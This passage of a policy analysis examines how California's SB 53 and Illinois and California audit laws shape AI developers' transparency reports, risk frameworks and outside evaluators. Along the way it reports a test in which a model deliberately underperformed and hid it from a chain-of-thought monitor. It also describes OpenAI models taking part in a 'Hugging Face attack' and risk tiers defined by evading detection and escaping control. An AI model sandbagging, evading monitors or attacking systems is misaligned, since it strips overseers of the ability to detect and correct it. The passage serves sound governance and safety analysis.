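The statute doesn't define "generally applicable". The phrase most naturally describes a rule that applies to all ordinary users, or to everyone in a broad group, without separate negotiation. A usage policy that forbids help with weapons clearly qualifies. A minimum age or a ban on use in certain countries should qualify too, because it applies to everyone under that age or in those countries.

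The main condition on using an open-weight model is usually its licence. Google DeepMind released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially, and contains no list of forbidden uses. A developer that chose this licence for a frontier model could complete the item in one line, and readers would learn from it that the licence rules out almost nothing.

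Companies that run models on their own computers often refer readers to another document for a model's acceptable uses. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. For Gemini Robotics-ER 2, it refers them mainly to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), so anyone checking what they may do with the robotics model has to open at least two documents.

It is debatable whether a report that refers readers elsewhere for the restrictions counts as "containing" them. A court might accept a direct link, which spares the company from copying a long policy into every report. But a linked policy can change after the release, and the report then no longer shows which rules applied at launch. The company could solve this by publishing a dated copy of the policy or by noting each policy change in the report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) already has a change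 log that could include such notes.

The word "generally" seems to exclude terms that a company agrees with selected customers. If a developer lets a government agency use a model for work that its public usage policy forbids, or turns off some safeguards for vetted security researchers, it could leave those terms out of this item. Lawful federal activity is outside the definition of catastrophic risk, so an arrangement with a federal agency might not appear in a large developer's risk summary either.

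These exceptions can matter more than the general rule. According to PyTorchKR, Google tested Neon's hacking skills with its security filters off, and it scored 48.3% on the ExploitGym test, compared with 54.8% for Carbon. Ordinary customers get Neon with the filters on. Google also planned to give members of its Fairwind Program a version with stronger cybersecurity abilities, called Neon for cyber. A reader who knew only the general restrictions would not know that some people outside Google could use a more capable hacking tool.

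Whether the law requires Google to disclose such terms may depend on how it gives customers access. If Neon for cyber is a substantially modified frontier model, it needs its own report. Every user of that version must belong to the Fairwind Program, so membership would be a generally applicable condition and the report would have to include it. If Google instead loosened the filters on ordinary Neon for the same customers, the risk would be much the same, but Google could treat the arrangement as a private exception.

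Companies have a good reason not to name the customers with special access, because a hacker who wanted the less restricted model would then know whom to attack. They could still disclose that an exception exists, which safeguards it relaxes and what kind of organisation qualifies. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) partly does this by covering access for Fairwind members separately from the safeguards for everyone else.

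### The value of the seven items

The basic items help people with practical questions. A business can check whether a model works in its customers' language, and a journalist can compare the release date with the date of the report. A researcher who finds a flaw can contact the company. If a company promotes to customers a use that its policy bans, the published restriction makes the contradiction easy to show.

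These items are less reliable for identifying the model that someone is using. The list doesn't include the model's name, though any sensible report will give it, and names can mislead. Since 8 October 2026, Google has automatically sent programmers' requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to its replacement, Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the old model's card no longer describes the model those programmers are using.

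More seriously, a developer can complete all seven items without testing the model for danger. A start-up could publish its web address and a contact form, then add "3 March 2027; English and Spanish; text; general-purpose assistant; no illegal use". That would probably be a complete report even if nobody at the company had checked whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, and the company wouldn't have to disclose that it had done no tests.

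### The case for a lighter duty

Only large developers must add risk summaries. The main reason to exempt smaller developers is cost. A credible test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon requires biologists and people skilled at defeating safeguards, and it costs about the same regardless of how many customers the developer has. The law firm Goodwin attributes Newsom's veto of SB 1047 to worries that the bill's requirements would hold back innovation at California's leading AI companies. That worry is stronger for a young company with little income and few specialists.

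The objection is that a company's revenue doesn't indicate how risky its models are, and open-weight models are the clearest example. A company that gives its model away may earn too little to reach the revenue threshold, even though it can't recall the copies and users can remove the safeguards.

The cost argument is also weaker for frontier developers than for small companies in general. The computing threshold excludes nearly every small company, and one that can pay for more than 10^26 training operations can probably pay for some safety tests. It may still struggle to hire the right people, which is a reason to require less testing from it than from Google, but it should still have to disclose whether it tested at all.

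Legislators could close much of this gap by adding an eighth item that requires developers to state whether they tested the model for catastrophic risks and, if so, for which ones. A company that had done no tests could comply with one sentence, and customers could decide how much that mattered to them. The state would also need a way to enforce this requirement, because SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller developer that publishes no report.

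## Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments

A large frontier developer must add four summaries to the seven basic items in its transparency report. These summaries are the only part of the report that must address danger, and the developer's own frontier AI framework largely determines their contents.

### From a danger threshold to a release decision

Section 22757.12(a), as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a framework to cover how the developer sets capability thresholds, tests the model, applies safeguards and decides whether to deploy. The developer chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards.

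OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, for biology risks using its Preparedness Framework. The framework has two main thresholds. A model is "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without human involvement.

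OpenAI can't test this directly, so it asks models questions about laboratory work and compares their scores with thresholds based mostly on how human experts did. The system card from OpenAI gives these results for the High threshold:

| Test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
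| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. With refusals counted this way, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High. On the raw scores, it would have passed two.

OpenAI then ran four biological design tests for the Critical threshold, and Astra fell short on all of them. In one, models had to predict how well certain bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. Astra scored 0.42 and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.45, both below the threshold of 0.75. OpenAI acknowledged that this threshold was hard to set and that it had relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It kept the High safeguards and released the model.

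A company may also be reluctant to find that a model has crossed a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force the company to slow down while its competitors kept going. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the work of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies.

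### The four required summaries

The transparency report must summarise:

- the catastrophic-risk assessments that the developer conducted under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- other steps the developer took to fulfil the framework's requirements for that model

For Astra, the first two would include the biology tests and their scores. The last item probably covers safeguards, which are not listed separately. OpenAI's card describes several safeguards, including encrypting saved copies of the model and monitoring it for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools.

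The statute doesn't define "summary". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes its safeguards chapter as a public summary of an internal report, which contained further details that might help attackers. The chapter is long and gives many test results, including failures. Another company might write only that it had assessed the model under its framework and found the risk acceptable. It could argue that this sentence summarises the assessment and its result, although readers wouldn't learn the threshold or the score.

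The ban on misleading statements somewhat limits what a company can leave out. A company that reported three reassuring tests and omitted a fourth, alarming one could be in breach, unless it could show that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But the summaries need to cover only assessments conducted "pursuant to" the framework. If a company ran an extra test that the framework didn't call for, it could argue that the result didn't belong in the report.

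If a developer skips a test it committed to in its framework, the test's absence from the report may be the only sign of the breach that outsiders can see.

### Thin and detailed frameworks

A company that makes specific promises about risk assessment has to disclose more, and takes on more legal risk, than one that makes vague promises. For example, a company that promises to "assess cyber risk as appropriate" before release can comply by writing a sentence or two. A company that promises to run a named hacking test, and to add specified safeguards if the model completes more than half the tasks, has to summarise how its model did on the test, and anyone can check whether it added the safeguards.

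xAI made a promise of the second kind in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. According to Gallagher, its framework barred the deployment of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. People could dispute that excuse, but they could see that xAI needed one.

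Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but it sets no numerical threshold. In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that Google first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations still applied, then added that it had run more. Without a threshold, outsiders had no figure they could use to check the first answer.

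Most frameworks have been fairly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling and colleagues, scored twelve developers' frameworks. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the developer would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and a company with no such commitment has no assessment of those risks to summarise.

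SB 53 may encourage companies to commit to little in the frameworks it requires. Shortly before the Act took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it, instead of using its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher says the compliance document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so the detailed commitments are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which isn't enforceable under the Act.

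Gallagher supports this flexibility by citing the policy writer Dean Ball's argument that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Companies might also stop publishing ambitious plans if every sentence became enforceable. And companies sometimes disclose more than the law requires. OpenAI's card for Astra has far more detail than SB 53 seems to demand, although OpenAI could leave out much of that detail next time without breaking the law.

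### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. It passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests and completed 80% of the attack scenarios on simulated networks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wasn't sure the model was capable enough to be High, but could not rule it out.

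In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own Preparedness Framework. The group said the framework required safeguards against misbehavior by a model with a High cyber rating, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have these safeguards in place before release. The group argued that breaking the framework also meant breaking SB 53.

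OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company had already called the wording "ambiguous" in the system card and explained that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

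The card supports part of the allegation. OpenAI had extensive safeguards against hackers misusing the model, including training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations and restricting suspicious accounts. It had much less protection against misalignment. It monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. If the framework did require misalignment safeguards, OpenAI probably didn't meet the requirement.

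OpenAI also conceded in the card that the wording could suggest that any internal deployment of a High cyber model needed the safeguards, regardless of the model's autonomy, which is essentially how the Midas Project read it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous. The writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher.

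Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence about autonomy was weak. The company said it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes such as the TerminalBench benchmark. It assumed the model had the higher level of hacking capability because it couldn't rule this out, but it didn't apply the same caution to autonomy. The card also reports that US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This makes the company's confidence harder to justify, though it doesn't prove that the model could secretly sabotage research, and OpenAI had not said how much autonomy would trigger the safeguards.

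SB 53's good-faith exception wouldn't necessarily protect OpenAI, because it covers false or misleading statements, and the duty to comply with a framework has no similar exception. A court would still have to decide what the framework meant. It might defer to OpenAI, which wrote the framework, or hold OpenAI responsible for unclear drafting, as courts often do with contracts. The Midas Project seems to have the better reading, but only a court or the attorney general could settle the question. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

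The argument about safeguards resumed after the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI said that its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model took part in the attack. Safety experts argued that the models might have reached a level at which OpenAI's own policies required it to pause their development (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

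### OpenAI's two frameworks

By then OpenAI also had the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which it names as its frontier AI framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework remains in use. In its announcement, OpenAI called it the foundation of its approach and said the new framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

The two documents categorize the risks differently. In the Astra card, OpenAI used the Preparedness Framework to rate biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Frontier Governance Framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It uses tiers from 1 to 3 instead of High and Critical.

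SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frontier AI frameworks, and OpenAI has now said which document is its framework. If the February dispute arose again today, OpenAI could argue that violating the Preparedness Framework doesn't by itself violate the law. The attorney general could reply that the newer document describes the two as working together and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details on how OpenAI governs deployment. OpenAI would still be liable for materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they concerned.

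### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second allegation was about the new framework. On 14 September 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini found no risk tiers in the system cards for the three major releases OpenAI had made since publishing the framework: the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 release and GPT-6 Astra. The group mainly complained that OpenAI had not published a loss-of-control assessment.

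OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, but its response to Forlini didn't explain why the tiers were missing. The company said that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

The framework only partly supports the allegation. According to Forlini, OpenAI promised to give every new model a tier in each of the four categories and attached particular safeguards to each tier. But the framework contains no tiers for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory. For the other categories, OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". The section on safeguards describes general measures and doesn't assign any to a particular tier.

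OpenAI says that it documents the results of its risk assessments in a model report, which it identifies as the "transparency report" under SB 53, and that it publishes details in system cards. It never expressly promises to publish the tiers, so the claim that it broke such a promise is weak.

For some categories, a reader can work out the tier anyway, because the definitions in the two frameworks are nearly the same:

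| Category in the new framework | Rating in the Astra card | Tier a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Critical | 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | High for biological and chemical | 2 for biological and chemical |
| Harmful manipulation | None under the Preparedness Framework | No tiers exist |
| Loss of control | Below High for AI self-improvement only | Unclear |

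The omission matters for loss of control. Tier 2 describes a model that is broadly equal to a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods. Tier 3 describes one that outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about AI self-improvement.

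The card contains much evidence on this subject. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it. A monitor reading only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this covertly. But when OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every successful attack. A reader could argue for Tier 2, and perhaps for part of Tier 3, but couldn't tell what OpenAI had decided.

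The stronger legal argument is based on SB 53. OpenAI says in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it made that estimate for Astra, SB 53 required a summary of the assessment and its results. If it didn't, it may have failed to follow its framework. OpenAI could answer that the card's many tests of alignment and monitoring are the summary, because SB 53 doesn't require an overall rating. That defence is reasonable, but a list of test scores is a poor substitute for the conclusion OpenAI drew from them. OpenAI could have largely avoided the dispute by adding a sentence that gave the tier and the reason for it.

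OpenAI updated the Astra card on 22 and 29 September, after the allegation. Its change log lists corrected health scores and new appendices but no risk tiers.

California officials have not publicly resolved either dispute. At the end of September the attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The announcement, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), said the office was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws. The office's November lawsuit also arose from that attack.

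### Undisclosed changes to frameworks

People can check a report against a safety framework only if they know which version applied and what had changed. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how clearly companies disclose such changes. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and each company's own account of its revisions.

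Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and recorded whether each was new, unchanged, stronger, weaker, moved to another document or dropped. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, the commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it bound the company. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn about the change.

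For eight of the twelve pairs, the company had published an account. These revisions contained 392 material changes:

| How the company's account treated the change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Identified only the commitment or the general kind of commitment | 134 | 34% |
| Did not identify it | 118 | 30% |

Zhu calls the combined share of the last two groups, 64%, the strict rate of silent revision. The other four pairs were all xAI revisions, and the company published no account of them.

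One Google DeepMind threshold covers models that speed up AI research. An earlier version gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of such acceleration. The next version replaced this figure with a comparison to "historical rates", while the announcement said that Google DeepMind had "sharpened" its capability levels. A later release report could accurately state that a model was below this threshold, but outsiders would find the claim harder to check.

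Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. That share falls to just under half if the 173 new commitments are also counted as material changes. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu doesn't infer that companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write announcements may be more interested in what is new.

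The exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu used Claude models to help with the first round of coding and to check its reliability, and no other person coded the changes independently. Two further Claude models often disagreed with the final coding about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The 30% figure depends less on that distinction, so it is more reliable. The broad finding that companies leave many changes out of their announcements looks sound.

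The study also includes documents that may not be binding under SB 53, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The change log for Anthropic's separate compliance framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but according to Zhu, Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts them. Someone reading an Anthropic system card from March 2026 can therefore see what the company says it changed later, but can't easily check the card against the framework that applied at the time.

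SB 53 requires developers to publish a justification when they materially change a framework, but not a list of the changes. Zhu proposes requiring such a list as well, which a marked-up copy showing every edit would satisfy. Anthropic published marked-up copies for five of the seven revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the copy showed all five material changes, while the accompanying written accounts left out or only partly identified two of them.

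In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI explained its reading of the Preparedness Framework in a system card and didn't edit the framework, so a marked-up copy wouldn't have settled the matter. If that reading narrowed the original commitment, and the Preparedness Framework was then the company's framework under SB 53, OpenAI had to publish a revised text and a justification within 30 days. It had no modification to publish if the reading was only a clarification. Developers could make such disputes easier to resolve by naming the framework version in every transparency report, keeping old versions online, and adding any interpretation they relied on to both the framework and the report.

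## How third-party evaluators figure in the reports

Under SB 53, a large developer's transparency report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in its catastrophic-risk assessments. The law doesn't require the developer to involve any, so it can lawfully report that none were involved unless its own framework promises outside evaluation. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but the developer decides how much to promise, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

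The Act does not define "third-party evaluator" or "extent". A company could write that two outside organisations tested the model, without naming them or saying what they tested, how long they had or what they found. The result of an outside test probably belongs in the report if the test was part of an assessment under the company's framework, but the company could leave it out if the evaluator ran the test on its own initiative. The ban on misleading statements means that a company would be taking a legal risk if it described an afternoon's testing as an extensive independent review.

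### Testing, red-teaming, reviewing and auditing

The phrase "independent experts evaluated the model" can describe several quite different jobs.

An evaluator who tests a model for one danger, such as help with biological weapons, mainly needs access to the model itself, ideally a version that doesn't refuse requests, because refusals can hide its capabilities. The evaluator also needs enough time. For example, a one-day test could have underestimated GPT-5.3-Codex, because US government testers saw it still making progress after tens of hours. A good test supports a conclusion only about that danger in that version of the model.

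Red-teamers attack the safeguards. They need the model as customers will get it, with its filters and monitoring switched on, and preferably a description of how the defences work. Rein's attack on Anthropic's internal systems took three weeks. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that these people couldn't get through in the time they had, so a result is hard to interpret if the report doesn't say how many people worked on the attack and for how many days.

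Someone who reviews a developer's own risk report checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and may never test the model. The reviewer needs the unredacted report, the underlying data and staff who will answer questions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. A reviewer can find flaws in the argument, but usually has to trust that the developer has shared all the relevant data.

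A compliance auditor compares what the company did with what the law and the company's own framework required. The auditor needs internal records and interviews with the people responsible. The auditor can conclude that the company kept its promises, but a company that promised little could pass and still release a dangerous model.

### Terms of access

METR's recent work on Anthropic shows how much the terms of an outside review can vary. METR staff reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, a general account of the risks from its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers misalignment. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR wrote the second review as part of a larger study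 inside the company, and *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the staffing and time for that study.

| | Misalignment review, 20 October | R&D review, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report only | The private risk report, internal data and about 15 staff interviews |
| Effort | "Relatively lightweight" | The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, for the whole study |
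| Anthropic's power over the text | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact non-public information |
| Use of that power | No redactions | METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on it |

METR took no payment for the November study, according to Bot Mutiny, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

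If Anthropic wrote in a transparency report that "METR reviewed our risk assessment", the sentence would be accurate whether METR had read one document or spent eleven weeks inside the company. Readers would learn very little from it, because those two kinds of review support very different levels of confidence. A developer's power to veto publication matters even when the developer doesn't use it on a particular review, because readers can't tell whether the published reviews are typical.

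Anthropic had begun to offer better terms shortly before either review appeared. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. METR had taken on the misalignment review before this announcement, so it did that review without the new access.

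Readers also need to know whose words they are reading. OpenAI published the finding about GPT-5.3-Codex in its own system card, so it chose the wording and what to include with it. SB 53 allows this and doesn't require developers to mention that an evaluator disagreed with them. Developers could mostly solve this by linking to the evaluator's own report and stating the evaluator's access, time, payment and right to publish. This would add perhaps a paragraph to a system card.

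### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

Anthropic published its 186-page risk report on 14 August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from automated research as "low", but was less confident than before because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models.

METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold" for AI that accelerates research.

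The argument was largely about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the published report, Anthropic said the speedup was considerable, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

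The public statement was literally consistent with 1.97, but someone who read only that statement couldn't have known how close the figure was or that Anthropic had doubts about it. METR had both versions, so it could see the difference.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted from the assessment most of the evidence METR found most informative. Given this uncertainty, "we may have crossed the threshold" describes the position better than a plain yes or no. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for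 AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

METR had been more critical of the evidence in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but mainly because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. A developer could truthfully summarise such a review as "METR agreed with our conclusion" without mentioning METR's criticisms of the evidence.

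Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the 83 days between the risk report and the November review. Even a thorough review can come too late for people deciding whether to rely on a new model.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states that makes outside scrutiny compulsory. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, the company must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins sets out the main rules:

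- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.
- The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act.
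- The audit report must say whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

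The audit could make the third-party item in release reports more reliable. An auditor who can see the unredacted record can check whether the outside evaluators did the work the company described. The auditor could also examine decisions the public never sees, such as whether an update was too small to need a new report.

But an annual audit is a poor substitute for evaluation at release. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.6 in the summer, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If an auditor had come at the end of that year, customers would already have been using the first of these models for ten months. Under the Act, the auditor checks whether the company complied, so they might not test the models at all. An evaluator who finds a dangerous capability before release can still persuade the company to delay the release or add safeguards. No state requires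 such an evaluation, although the EU's code of practice commits its signatories to external evaluation in some circumstances.

### California's auditor laws

Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither law appears to require developers to undergo an audit, although Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, refers to California's "new audit requirements".

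SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that it does not require any developer to engage one or to have an audit. A designated organisation may charge market rates, but it must be free of the developer's control. It must also report each year on its own methods and funding, though the law doesn't require it to publish its findings about any model.

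Earlier versions of the bill gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes drafts under which certifying a model would have helped its developer defend a lawsuit over harm, first as a full defence and later as a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it. This removes the danger that a lenient certificate would shield a careless company, but it also leaves companies with less to gain from hiring a strict verifier.

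The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered people from selling or conducting covered audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators weakened one independence rule. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the enacted version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

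SB 813 defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a laboratory that only tests models for dangerous capabilities wouldn't have to register. The register will also open as much as a year after the Illinois audits begin, so the first auditors may start work without it. Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its legislature has asked a commission to study licensing, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that favours audits.

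### Scarce evaluators and immature methods

Few organisations can do this work. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. METR's November study of one question at one company took roughly 28 person-weeks, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon within seven weeks. Evaluators can't study every release in that depth, so it makes more sense to run short tests of the most dangerous capabilities at each release and do a deeper review once or twice a year. Compulsory audits should attract new firms, but a firm that is good at checking records may not be able to tell whether a biology test was well designed.

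A more basic objection is that nobody yet knows how to audit some of these risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people talk about verification as if the science were further along than it is. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests. This is a strong reason to distrust a simple "pass" on loss of control, but a weaker reason to do without reviewers, since METR could notice a miscounted survey answer or an uninformative "less than two" without a settled science.

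### Independence from the developer

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic could withdraw METR's access, while a bank can't send its supervisors away.

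Evaluators can also depend on a developer for resources. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided for free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR did the work with a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack.

METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that these ties don't determine its conclusions, but it doesn't address the point about authority. The Illinois law partly addresses it, because a developer can't legally refuse an audit. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, though, and the ban on financial interests doesn't cover friendships, although the auditor must disclose conflicts of interest. Transparency Coalition argues that reputation keeps auditors honest, citing the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed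 after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Arthur Andersen had a reputation to protect and still approved false accounts.

### Security and contact with staff

Every outsider with access to unreleased models or company secrets is a possible target for thieves. METR (2026) reported two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

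Evaluators can protect confidential information by restricting who sees it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and withholds the most confidential from most of its own staff. Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on the premises. Restrictions on notes, however, make it harder for an auditor to check a conclusion or defend it later.

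Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and that the company had objected to how Korbak did it. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute that account.

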